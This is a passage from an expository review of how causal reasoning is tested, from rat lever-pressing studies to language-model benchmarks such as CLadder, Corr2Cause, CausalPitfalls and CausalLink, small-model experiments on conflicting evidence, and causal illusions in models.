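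Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal Reasoning" in Rats*, repeated both experiments and proposed a simpler explanation, that a rat busy with the lever can't also be at the feeder. They found that lever pressing went up where visits to the feeder went down. Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that rats readily pressed the lever and then visited the feeder when the other sound was playing, and that rats which produced the tone didn't press reliably more often than rats which only heard it. But they could make the second point only for the first experiment, because a programming error had destroyed the lever data from the later ones.

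Later experiments made the causal explanation harder to defend. In *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012) found that pressing an unfamiliar lever reduced the response to the signal after either kind of training. The causal account predicts a reduction only after common-cause training. Pressing the lever made no difference when the rats had already learned that it could produce the signal, even though, on the causal account, those rats had the best reason to discount the signal.

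Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, reproduced the original difference with 20 rats, but recorded behaviour continuously and analysed it in two-second steps. Rats about to press the lever visited the feeder unusually often, and their visits then dropped below the normal level around the press. Rats whose lever did nothing showed the same rise and fall when they touched it, even though there was no tone for them to discount. Bowers and Timberlake attribute the pattern to a feeding sequence in which a hungry rat searches and then grabs. They also note that the rats could see during the test that the light was off. If a rat believed that the light caused the food, the tone should have given it no further information about the food, whether or not the rat had produced the tone itself.

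So the best-known behavioural evidence for causal reasoning in rats may come from how rats feed. The two rats heard the same tones, but one always heard the tone in the middle of a particular sequence of behaviour. A test on a language-model agent can have the same flaw. An agent that has just issued a command has that command and its output in its context, while an agent that reads about somebody else's command has different text. If the two behave differently, the difference in text may be the cause. The safer comparison keeps the agent's action and its wording fixed and changes only the causal story, as in the two versions of the server log.

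*Associative foundation of causal learning in rats* illustrates the other way a test can fail. Rats learned that they could produce a sound, and after experimenters paired that sound with something unpleasant, the rats avoided producing it. They could have been reasoning about the effects of their action, but a chain of associations from the action to the sound to the unpleasant event would produce the same behavior, so the result can't separate the two explanations.

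### Controls against recall and wording

A language model may have read about the system in a test item. "Turn it off and on again" is common advice, and a model that merely repeats it gets version A of the server pair right. Invented names such as pixin and sonin prevent the model from using such advice. They also remove knowledge that an agent could properly use, such as the fact that a fault exists before the server is restarted, so the description has to state everything the answer depends on. If an agent succeeds with familiar names and fails with invented ones, it may be relying on remembered facts about servers, which is a different weakness from following correlations.

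Another method is to describe relations that contradict common knowledge, such as a type of server that is damaged by restarting. Recall then leads to the wrong choice instead of merely giving no help. An agent might doubt the description, which could be sensible outside a test, so the item should state that the description is accurate.

A test must also control for the order and wording of its descriptions. Hobbhahn and Lieberum told GPT-3 that a blue ball hit a red ball, which hit a green ball, which fell into a hole, and asked which ball started the chain. They repeated the test with nonsense words in place of the balls. Because the answer was the first thing named, they also switched the order of the first two sentences. The switch had a large effect on the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model when the prompt contained no worked examples, but little effect when it contained one or five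 examples in the same switched order, which might suggest that the model had understood the task.

Hobbhahn and Lieberum then gave the examples in one order and the question in the other, and accuracy fell by about 0.2. In some of these cases, five examples did worse than one. The model seems to have partly copied the position of the answer from the examples. They ran no statistical tests, and their models are long out of date, but switching the order is still a good control, because a model that has learned "name the second ball" from its examples passes every item that keeps the same order.

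A test must measure how often an agent reverses its choice when the causal story changes, and how often it does so when only the names, order or phrasing change. The agent should reverse its choice only in the first case. A 40% reversal rate when the causal story changes would be weak evidence of causal reasoning if the agent also reversed its choice in 35% of cases when only the sentence order changed.

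Before running a test, its designers can also work out how simple policies would score on it, as in the table for the server pair. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024), in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, did this systematically for a test of people. Participants saw correlations among four variables, along with two or three causal diagrams offered as explanations. Each diagram came with a recommended action and the payoff to expect if the diagram was correct. The correlations were enough to rule out the wrong diagrams. Ambuehl and Thysen listed the rules a person might use, such as checking the diagrams against the data, believing the diagram with the most attractive payoff or spending as little as possible. They then chose a series of problems in which each rule would produce a different pattern of choices, and proved that participants' choices would reveal how common each rule was.

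Close to 40% of the students consistently chose the correct diagram, compared with 5% of a sample of the general US population. About 15% of the students used simple correlations but couldn't draw the right conclusions from conditional ones (those with another variable held fixed). As a second check, Ambuehl and Thysen hid the correlations from some participants and measured how much the share of correct choices fell. The two methods gave similar estimates. The same check works on a language-model agent, because an agent that does as well without the log as with it wasn't using the log.

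### Answers, predictions and costly choices

A tester can ask the agent whether restarting helps, ask it how many servers would recover, or let it set the rule and count the recoveries. The first, a stated answer, is the easiest to collect and the easiest to get right for the wrong reason. A model can learn from text that correlation doesn't imply causation and repeat this whenever a question mentions a correlation. In version A, that would lead the model to doubt that restarts do harm, but not to find out that they help.

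An agent's predictions reveal more about what went wrong than its choices do. In version A, the correct recovery rates are 0.70 with a restart and 0.50 without. An agent that ignores the confounder predicts 0.54 and 0.66, while one that thinks severity explains the whole difference and restarts do nothing predicts 0.60 for both. The first agent would leave the servers alone and the second might too, so their choices may not distinguish them. Because Waldmann and Hagmayer used predictions in their experiments, we can tell that their students moved towards the right answer without always reaching it. But an agent may calculate a prediction correctly when asked for one and never make the calculation during a task.

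A choice with consequences tests how the agent uses its beliefs, and putting a price on one of the actions makes the test more informative. In version A, a restart is worth 0.2 of a recovery. A causal agent should therefore restart servers at any price below 0.2, and the price at which it stops measures the effect it believes a restart has. A price can also separate the two kinds of agent when the correlation and the effect favour the same action. When the engineers mostly restarted mild cases, the apparent benefit in the log was 0.52. At a price of 0.3 per restart, an agent that follows the correlation keeps restarting and loses 0.1 on each server, while a causal agent stops.

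Choices also depend on things other than causal beliefs. Ambuehl and Thysen's participants paid for their actions out of their earnings, and about 30% of the students favoured whichever diagram recommended the cheapest action, plausibly because they were reluctant to pay for something they didn't understand. An equally cautious agent would leave the servers alone in version B and appear to have reasoned correctly. The version with exchanged labels guards against this, because restarting is then the right choice in version B. A language-model agent has no earnings at stake, so the task must also tell it what to maximise, including how much a recovery is worth and what a restart costs. Otherwise an agent that correctly understands the effect of restarting could still refuse because it has a different view of the goal.

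## Do language models answer questions about interventions correctly?

The simplest way to test whether a language model understands interventions is to describe a system and ask what would happen if somebody changed part of it. Benchmarks are sets of such questions with known answers. In 2026, models that wrote out their reasoning got more than 90% right on CLadder, a widely used benchmark whose prompts give the causal graph and all the probabilities. Models from 2024 and 2025 did much worse when they had to analyse raw data, identify an unmentioned confounder or keep track of many variables.

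A score means little unless we know how well a model could do while ignoring the causal story. On the benchmarks below, a model that gives the same answer to every question can score anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the mix of correct answers and the scoring rule.

### CLadder: the prompt gives the graph and the numbers

CLadder dates from 2023. It is a program that writes yes-or-no questions, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each item combines a causal graph, a question about it, an engine that calculates the answer and a template that turns the whole into English. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Many items about the effect of an action have the following form, here with servers as the subject:

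> Restarting a server has a direct effect on recovery. The probability of recovery is 40% for servers that are not restarted and 65% for servers that are. Will restarting a server increase the chance of recovery?

*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that GPT-4 got 70.4% of CLadder's questions right in 2023 when prompted to reason step by step. Three later models trained to reason before answering did much better on a sample of 100 questions: DeepSeek-R1 got 92.0%, o1 89.0% and o3-mini 92.2%. *CRAwDAD* warns that CLadder's categories differ greatly in difficulty, so a score on a small sample depends on how many questions come from each category.

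Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, avoided this problem by generating 9,866 new questions with the CLadder program. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its working first. Deterministic counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case, assuming chance plays no part. Only 74 questions covered back-door adjustment, so those scores are uncertain by 5 to 11 percentage points either way.

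| | All questions | Effect of an action | Back-door adjustment | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 62.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 37.8 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 97.4 | 94.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 92.4 | 93.4 |

The random forest is a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Clarke and colleagues trained it on superficial features of each question, such as its length, the first two probabilities and whether the question contains phrases like "more likely". None of these features describes the causal graph, but the forest did better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning.

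It does well on the effects of actions because most of those questions need only a comparison of two numbers. In the item above, 65% is more than 40%, so the answer is yes. A correlation-follower makes the same comparison, and a causal agent would give the same answer because nothing confounds the restart. Some items contain as many as seven probabilities, but comparing the first two still almost always gives the right answer. For example, if an item based on the server log began with the recovery rates for severe faults, 0.3 without a restart and 0.5 with one, a model could compare them and answer correctly without weighting anything by severity, because those rates already hold severity fixed. High scores in this column, including GPT-4's 98.5%, are therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning.

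Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background, the causal graph or both lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. One would expect this if the models compare the first two probabilities, although a model might also guess the missing graph from the names of the variables. Removing some or all of the probabilities lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% that Clarke and colleagues expected from pure guessing. However, some questions can be answered without the probabilities. If X and Y both cause V and nothing else connects them, changing X can't affect Y whatever the probabilities are, so a model can answer from the graph alone.

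They conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. Companies don't publish this data, so outsiders can't check, but some scores suggest that learned patterns aren't the whole explanation. The forest did no better than guessing on deterministic counterfactuals, while GPT-5.5 got 94.0% of them right with reasoning and 70.1% without it. The model had presumably seen the same training data in both cases, so a pattern it had simply absorbed should have helped it without reasoning too.

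A further test used *CounterBench* (2025), a benchmark of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Every GPT model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, but the random forest scored 79.1% after training only on CLadder. The GPT models' skill may not carry over to similar questions, though it is odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, and that the forest did so well after having no success on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. Part of the result may be explained by patterns in CounterBench's questions or by the prompt, which required a one-word answer.

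### Corr2Cause: the model has to work out the graph

An agent usually has to find out for itself which variables affect which. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built the Corr2Cause benchmark to test this step. They listed every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, worked out which correlations and independences each graph implies, and put these into sentences. The model reads the sentences and judges a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the sentences, and the prompt states that there are no hidden variables. Two small items in the benchmark's style show how this works:

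- A correlates with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of B. **Claim:** A directly causes C.
- A correlates with B and with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of C given B. **Claim:** A directly causes B.

In the first example, the claim that A causes C is valid. A and B are uncorrelated, but they would be correlated if C caused both or passed on an effect from one to the other, so both arrows must point into C. In the second example, the claim that A causes B is invalid, because the fork A ← B → C fits the sentences as well as the chain A → B → C.

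Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" is right 84.8% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of accepted claims that are valid) with recall R (the share of valid claims that the model accepts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The models of 2023 did little better than a model that accepts every claim. Always answering "valid" gives a precision of 0.152 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 26.4%, compared with 0 for always answering "invalid". Among the 17 models in the study, the best scored 33.4% and GPT-4 scored 29.1%. One version of GPT-3 accepted every claim and so scored 26.4%.

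Later work showed that part of the difficulty was organising the reasoning. The PC algorithm, a standard procedure for this problem, starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given other variables. It then points arrows into common effects and works out as many of the remaining directions as it can. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, led models through these steps one question at a time. This improved the results of five models, and the improvement held when the variable names and wording changed.

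Reasoning models improved even without such guidance. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports an F1 of 64.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 66.3% for o3-mini. Prompts that split the task into four stages raised these scores to 79.8% and 83.8%. By 2025, models could recover much of the causal structure of small systems from a complete list of correlations. An agent working from a log would also have to calculate the correlations itself, and it could rarely be sure there were no hidden variables.

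### Does a causal relation survive an intervention?

CLadder requires arithmetic and Corr2Cause requires long chains of logic, so a model can fail on either despite understanding interventions. Kasetty and colleagues designed a test that requires neither. Each prompt describes a graph with two or three variables and an intervention on one of them. For example, if A causes B, B causes C, and somebody has intervened on B, the model must determine whether A causes a change in C. The answer is no, because setting B from outside removes the arrow from A to B. If the intervention were on A, the answer would be yes.

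A model might answer "no" only because it misread the graph and thought that A never affected C. So the researchers also asked about the system before the intervention, and counted an item as correct only if the model got both answers right. Random guessing achieves this a quarter of the time. A model that understands the graph but ignores interventions also gets both answers right when the intervention leaves the relation intact, so only items where the intervention breaks the relation can show whether a model takes interventions into account.

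On a selection of such items with random letters as variable names, GPT-4 got between 80% and 100% right, depending on the graph and the variable that was set. GPT-4o got between 93% and 100%, and GPT-3.5 between 40% and 80%. Each figure is based on only 15 sets of names, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the better models clearly applied the rule that an intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, at least when the prompt described a small graph and specified the intervention.

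### Are the right answers memorised?

If models can only repeat causal facts from their training text, as the "causal parrots" conjecture holds, they should fail on questions that contradict those facts or concern invented things. Kasetty and colleagues tested this with variable names from a published collection of real causes and effects. If a prompt states that altitude affects temperature but that somebody has set the temperature by hand, a model that merely repeats the familiar fact will answer that altitude still changes the temperature. GPT-4 didn't consistently make this mistake. With familiar names it scored between 73% and 100%, and its lowest score was one item below the corresponding score with random letters.

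CLadder supports the same conclusion for a more recent model, GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Some of CLadder's questions replace ordinary nouns with nonsense words, and others describe causal relations that contradict common sense. The model correctly answered 94.1% of the nonsense-word questions and 95.2% of those that contradict common sense, compared with 94.2% of the easy set. Its score therefore can't come from recalling facts about the world.

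Models can still memorise patterns in the wording when the variables are invented. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on Corr2Cause, whose variables are only letters, and the best model reached an F1 of 94.7%. Its score fell to 67.9% when the alphabet was reversed, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, and to 55.5% when the claims were rephrased. A fine-tuned GPT-2 fell from 94.3% to 32.0% when the letters changed. The models had no facts about A and B to recall, so they must have relied partly on the letters and phrases themselves.

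Clarke and colleagues found similar sensitivity in GPT-5.2. The model answered one CLadder question correctly in all 100 attempts, but was almost always wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right only 8% of the time. Both questions asked for an ordinary probability rather than the effect of an intervention, so the example shows that the model's answers are fragile but doesn't show that it confuses correlation with causation.

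Memorised associations can also override data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave three models data on a drink and asked whether it was good for health. The drink was beneficial in one dataset and harmful in the other, and each dataset was shown once with the drink named "HealthPlus" and once with it named "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful in both datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model got two of the four right, as it would have done without looking at the data. Four answers per model can only illustrate the problem, but the models had to analyse this data themselves, whereas CLadder gives them the relevant probabilities.

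### Raw data and confounders that nobody mentions

Du and colleagues' main benchmark, CausalPitfalls, tests models on this harder task. It covers 15 kinds of problem, each with five datasets of more than 500 rows. One kind is Simpson's paradox, the reversal seen in the server log. In one dataset, the treatment is a drug and the confounder is the patients' age.

Another is Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated things seem related because of which cases the data include. Suppose that 10% of people have disease A, 10% have disease B, and neither disease affects the other. A hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Of its patients with A, 10% also have B, while all of those without A have B, since otherwise they wouldn't have been admitted. In the hospital's records, A would therefore appear to protect people from B. This is the opposite of the mistake in Simpson's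 paradox, because the analyst has looked only within a group that both diseases helped to define.

Each question comes in five versions with fewer and fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment causally affects the outcome. The models answered once by reading the data directly and once by writing code to analyse it. GPT-4o then marked the answers against a list of points, so there is no baseline score for random guessing. The table shows the percentage of available marks earned by o4-mini, the best of the ten models, and by GPT-4.1. The second column combines Simpson's and Berkson's paradoxes, and the last two columns cover all 15 problems.

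| | All questions | Simpson's and Berkson's paradoxes | Most hints | No hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, reading the data | 40.7 | 41.4 | 60.7 | 17.8 |
| o4-mini, writing code | 43.0 | 62.0 | 56.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reading the data | 25.2 | 17.3 | 38.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, writing code | 37.3 | 47.1 | 57.8 | 19.7 |

Running code helped both models a lot with the two paradoxes. This suggests that some of their failures came from trying to average hundreds of rows by reading them, and such failures are weak evidence about how well the models understand causes. Weaker models gained nothing or lost marks, since their code often failed to run. Even with code, GPT-4.1 still depended on hints about what to look for, earning 57.8% of the marks when the question included them and 19.7% when it didn't.

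The marking may exaggerate this drop. For Simpson's paradox, an answer gets full marks only if it identifies the confounder, compares the subgroups and states that the overall figure is misleading. The hardest version of the question includes no instruction to do any of this, so a short, correct answer would lose marks. The marks are also approximate, because the marks GPT-4o gave differed from those given by three statistics students by an average of 11% of the maximum. A drop is still plausible, because in the hardest version the model has to notice a confounder that the easy versions mention. These models are now at least a year old, and the CLadder scores show that reasoning models have improved since, but not that they have become better at noticing unmentioned confounders.

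### More variables

*CausalLink* (Feng and Rudzicz, 2025) lets the model gather its own evidence in a world of shapes that cause each other to move. The model might have to find out whether a moving triangle makes a square move. It sees which shapes are moving, can start a still shape or stop a moving one, and chooses when to answer yes or no. The rules are different each time, so remembered facts don't help.

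In the 84 cases with two or three shapes, the best of twelve models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, was right 95.2% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 90.4% of the time. Always answering "no" would score 56%. GPT-4o-mini came close to doing that, and scored 66.6%. It was right in every case where the correct answer was "no" but in only 24% of the others.

Feng and Rudzicz then tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with four to seven shapes. Accuracy fell as the number of shapes grew, and was below chance with seven. They argue that adding shapes requires more record-keeping but not a different kind of reasoning, so the decline may mean that the models lack genuine causal reasoning. That doesn't follow, because a person who understood the rules perfectly could also lose track of seven shapes.

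The example failures with few shapes are more informative. In one case, the triangle moves the square, the square moves the circle, and the question is whether the square causes the circle to move. The model held the square, but the square kept moving because the triangle was still driving it. The model then held the triangle, all three shapes stopped, and the model wrongly answered "no". It had found the first cause in the chain but never started the square on its own to see whether the circle would follow. Such mistakes made up 43% of the failures among the three best models. In another 15%, the model inferred a causal relation because two shapes had behaved alike.

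The rules of the game contribute to these mistakes. A standard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, but in this game, holding a shape has no effect while another shape is driving it. The player must first stop the other causes, and a larger graph usually has more of them. The result therefore depends on planning experiments as well as understanding what an intervention does.

Roy and Parbhoo made Corr2Cause harder in a similar way, extending it to between 7 and 24 variables with 1,000 items for each size. GLM-5.1, answering directly, got 62.4% right. A much smaller model they fine-tuned for the task got 69.7% with 7 to 10 variables and 35.1% with 21 to 24. But every claim in the extended set is invalid, so a model could improve its score just by rejecting more claims, and one that always answered "invalid" would get 100%. The scores show how often a model accepts claims that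 the correlations don't support, but not whether it would recognise a valid one.

Their results on the original benchmark are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They report an F1 of 34.2% for GLM-5.1 with reasoning switched on, about half of what *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* found for o3-mini a year earlier. The test items and prompts differed, so the low score may come from the set-up rather than the model. For both reasons, the extended benchmark is weak evidence about what current models can do with large graphs.

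### Causal facts learned in training

In all these tests, the evidence about the system is in the prompt or arrives during the conversation. An agent also relies on what it learned in training, which is harder to test because nobody knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) avoids this problem by fine-tuning language models on text about an invented world. The text gives examples of how the world behaves, based on a causal graph in which each variable follows a logical rule. The researchers then ask the models to make simple predictions, draw conclusions from observations and predict the results of interventions.

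The models learned the individual rules. They also handled changes in how often different situations occurred, as long as training had included some examples of the new mix. They struggled to combine rules into chains they hadn't seen, to handle new structures and to transfer what they had learned from one task to another. Suppose a model has learned from separate texts that opening a valve starts a pump and that the pump switches on a lamp. It may answer questions about each link correctly but still fail to predict that opening the valve will switch on the lamp.

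This contrasts with GPT-4's success, reported by Zečević and colleagues, on chains of invented things described in the prompt. The difference may be that a model can copy links from the prompt into its reasoning one after the other, but has to recall each link first if it learned them from separate training texts. The fine-tuning study concludes that models store local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole. Fine-tuning on a small artificial world may also be a poor guide to what models learn from a large and varied body of text, where people often describe whole chains.

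### From an answer to a choice

Benchmark questions name the action and the outcome, and words such as "causally" or the do() notation show that a correlation won't be enough. But an agent that manages servers gets a log and a goal, and has to realise for itself that it matters how the engineers chose which servers to restart. The falling scores on CausalPitfalls suggest that models often miss this step without a hint. In CausalLink, Gemini 2.0 Flash could carry out the reasoning but didn't reliably find it on its own. Telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy only from 84.3% to 85.5%, but giving it the right sequence of steps raised it to 97.6%.

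A correct yes or no may also not be enough for an agent to act on. If restarts have downsides, the agent needs to know how much they help.

On the other hand, an agent can choose well even when its answer is wrong. If restarts are free and a model estimates the two recovery rates at 0.60 and 0.55 when they are really 0.70 and 0.50, it would fail any benchmark that grades the estimates. But it would still restart every server, and its regret would be zero.

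## Which does a model follow when the correlation and the intervention in its prompt disagree?

Suppose the log of 1,000 faults has no severity column, but the engineers have also run a small trial. For each of 100 further faults, they tossed a coin to decide whether to restart the server. Of the 50 servers they restarted, 35 recovered, compared with 25 of the 50 they left alone. The estimated benefit of a restart is 0.2 in the trial, but in the log the recovery rate is 0.54 with a restart and 0.66 without.

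An agent that reads both the log and the trial should go by the trial. The trial is small, but assigning restarts by coin flip removed the confounding, which remains in the log however large it is. An agent that adds the rows together gets 305 recoveries in 550 with a restart and 355 in 550 without, so it doesn't restart the servers. At these rates, it would keep making that mistake until the trial had more than 300 servers in each group.

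As of early October 2026, no published test appears to give a leading language model both a confounded log and trial data on the same action. Du and colleagues' benchmark questions on Simpson's paradox supply only observational data. The most direct evidence comes from small models that one researcher trained to test this.

### Small models with contradictory records

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, a preprint from July, trained networks of about 25 million parameters on worlds generated by a program. Each world is a structural causal model with between 5 and 12 variables. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder Z affects X and Y in opposite directions, while X itself raises Y. The preprint gives these equations for one of them:

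X = ρA tanh(Z) + √(1 − ρ²) U

Y = −ρB tanh(Z) + C tanh(X) + 0.3U

Here U is random noise, and A, B and C are constants. The function tanh is S-shaped, and its output lies between −1 and 1. The strength of the confounding, ρ, is 0.9. In a sample from this world, X and Y have a correlation of −0.86, but intervening to move X from −1 to 1 raises Y by about 1.06.

In each prompt, Xun gave the model a few records from one world and asked what Y would be if somebody set X to a given value. The records were observational, interventional or both; an interventional record lists the variables after somebody set X. Xun asked about five values of X and fitted a straight line to the answers. A slope above 0.05 counted as the right sign, a slope below −0.05 as the wrong sign, and anything in between as flat. The table shows how many worlds fell into each category. Each row is for a separately trained model.

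| Records in the prompt | Right sign | Flat | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The 29 wrong signs in the first row aren't errors of causal reasoning, because nothing in the prompt could have revealed the hidden confounder. Copying the correlation was also sensible because, as Xun points out, few pairs of variables in these worlds are confounded. The same lack of information affects another of Xun's claims, that adding interventional examples to the training data doesn't teach a model the direction of an effect. Accuracy stayed between 20% and 50% as the share of such examples rose from none to all, but those models also had only observational records in their prompts.

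The mixed prompts are a fairer test because they include evidence of the true effect. They contained four observational and two interventional records, compared with four interventional records in the last row, so the model might have had too little evidence. Xun increased the interventional records in the mixed prompts to four and got the same counts.

Another possible explanation is that the models differed because of their training. To check this, Xun took the model trained on mixed prompts and deleted the observational records when testing it. It then got the sign right in seven of nine worlds. That is a small sample, but a larger experiment with the same model points the same way. The prompts always had four interventional records, and Xun varied the number of observational ones across 37 worlds:

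| Observational records | Right sign | Flat | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 11 |

With two observational records, the model still got the sign of the effect right in most cases, and most of its failures were predictions of no effect. It often reversed the effect only when it was given four observational records.

Some of this may be distraction rather than reliance on the correlation. In a further test on 33 worlds, the model got 16 signs right with four genuine observational records and 25 right when zeros replaced their contents. It got 21 right with records from a different world, and 20 with the numbers shuffled to destroy the correlations. Irrelevant numbers therefore accounted for about half of the drop from 25 to 16. The rest is what we would expect if the model follows the correlation, but the difference between genuine and irrelevant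 records was only marginally significant.

### How many wrong signs would noise produce?

An interventional record shows a single result, and that result is partly random. Suppose moving X from −1 to 1 raises Y by 1 on average, but the difference between two individual results has a standard deviation of 1.55. The difference will be negative about 26% of the time. A model that read the records perfectly would still report the wrong sign in those cases.

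Xun estimated this error rate by simulating a perfect interpolator, a program that always draws the best-fitting line through four interventional records. It got the sign wrong 26% of the time. To reduce the noise, Xun drew eight separate sets of records for each question and averaged the answers before fitting the line. Averaging n sets divides the variance by n, so in the example above, eight sets would cut the standard deviation to 0.55 and the error rate to about 3%. The simulated rate fell less, to 17% with two sets, 12% with four and 9% with eight, presumably because some worlds have weak effects that are still hard to detect.

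At an error rate of 9%, a perfect interpolator would get four or five of the 50 worlds wrong. The model with only interventional records got four wrong, so noise could account for all of its reversals. Noise would produce 19 or more reversals about once in 40 million attempts. This calculation slightly favours Xun's conclusion because it assumes four interventional records, while the mixed prompts had two. However, the result was the same when the mixed prompts had four.

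The averaging also means these counts describe a model's typical answer over eight sets of records. In practice, an agent usually has only one set, and from one set this noisy, even perfect reasoning would get the direction wrong a quarter of the time.

### Was the model reading the interventions at all?

The effect was positive in every training world and in all 50 test worlds, so a model that ignored its prompt and always answered that raising X raises Y would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun found out how much this mattered by converting 50 confounded problems from CLadder into the format of the worlds. The true effect was negative in 27 of them. The model trained on interventional records alone got the sign wrong in 24 of those 27, and the model trained on mixed records got it wrong in 25. In the other 23, both models' answers rose with the size of the effect, so they were using some information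 from the records, but not the sign.

This makes the deletion test harder to interpret. Removing the observational records may have let the model use the interventional ones, as Xun concludes. It may also have returned the model to its default answer that X raises Y, which happened to be right in every test world.

Xun then retrained both models on worlds where the effect was positive or negative at random. With interventional records alone, the slopes in worlds like those from training averaged 74% of the correct value, so a model of this size can learn to read the direction of the effect. With mixed records, the average was −6%, close to a flat line. The retrained model no longer reversed the effect, but it still didn't use the interventional records. On the CLadder problems, its answers did follow the observational correlation, so whether it followed the correlation depended on the worlds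 in the test.

Xun repeated the original comparison with models of 930 million parameters. The larger model with mixed records got the sign wrong in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer, compared with 3 of 50 for the larger model with interventional records alone. But the larger interventional-only model gave mostly flat answers and got only 14 of the 50 right, while the small one got 41. Xun couldn't say whether the training method or too little training was to blame.

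These models are all far smaller than deployed systems, and they were trained only on strings of numbers and variable names built from 41 symbols. Their training data didn't explain what a randomised trial is or why it deserves more weight than a log, whereas a commercial model's training data includes a great deal about both. The experiments show that a network can learn to interpret interventional records and still fail to use them when the prompt also contains observational ones, but they can't show how often a commercial model would fail this way.

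### Seeing an effect where the rates are equal

Xun's models had learned to answer that effects are positive. Commercial models may have a similar tendency with treatments, since people write more about remedies that work than about remedies that do nothing. Psychologists test people for this with the contingency judgment task, which *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes as the usual procedure. Participants see a series of cases, with or without a possible cause and with or without an outcome, and then judge how the two are related. In the cases of most interest, the outcome is equally common either way:

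| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

The contingency is the difference between the two recovery rates, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. People often rate such a pill as partly effective, which psychologists call an illusion of causality.

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 such cases. The scenario came from a study of people, *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, whose participants imagined that they were doctors finding out whether a drug called Batatrim worked. The models had to rate a treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective", and the prompt forbade any explanation. A follow-up under the same main title, by Carro, Mester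 and colleagues (2025), ran each list ten times:

| | Mean rating | Ratings of zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The 2024 averages were within about three points of these. Scores were no lower for invented treatments for invented diseases than for real medicines, so the models weren't simply recalling which drugs work.

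Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as an illusion, but equal recovery rates in a log don't prove that a treatment does nothing. Suppose 75% of the restarted servers had severe faults, compared with 25% of the others. With the recovery rates from the server example, both groups would recover 60% of the time, even though a restart raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. The prompts didn't say how the doctors chose which patients to treat, so a model could reasonably suspect that the treated patients were sicker. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes an experiment in which people assumed, unprompted, that untreated patients were less ill or had stronger immunity. This assumption probably doesn't fully explain the illusion in people, though. Telling them that the patients had been randomly assigned did not weaken it, according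 to *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated conditions does not diminish causal illusions*.

Another problem is that the rating scale has no negative values, so a hesitant or careless answer can only make the treatment look effective. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* makes this criticism of studies on people. Claude's and Gemini's median ratings were both 50, which could mean "quite effective" or "unsure". The models also had to compare up to 100 cases without writing down any counts.

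More importantly, neither study included lists in which the treatment helped or harmed. A rating of 75 for a harmful drug would mean that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the data, while a rating of 20 would mean that it was using the data but starting from too high a point. Carro and colleagues suggest adding such lists in future work. Until then, the ratings are evidence that these 2024 models were poor at recognising equal rates in a long list, but only weak evidence about how they reason from correlation to cause.

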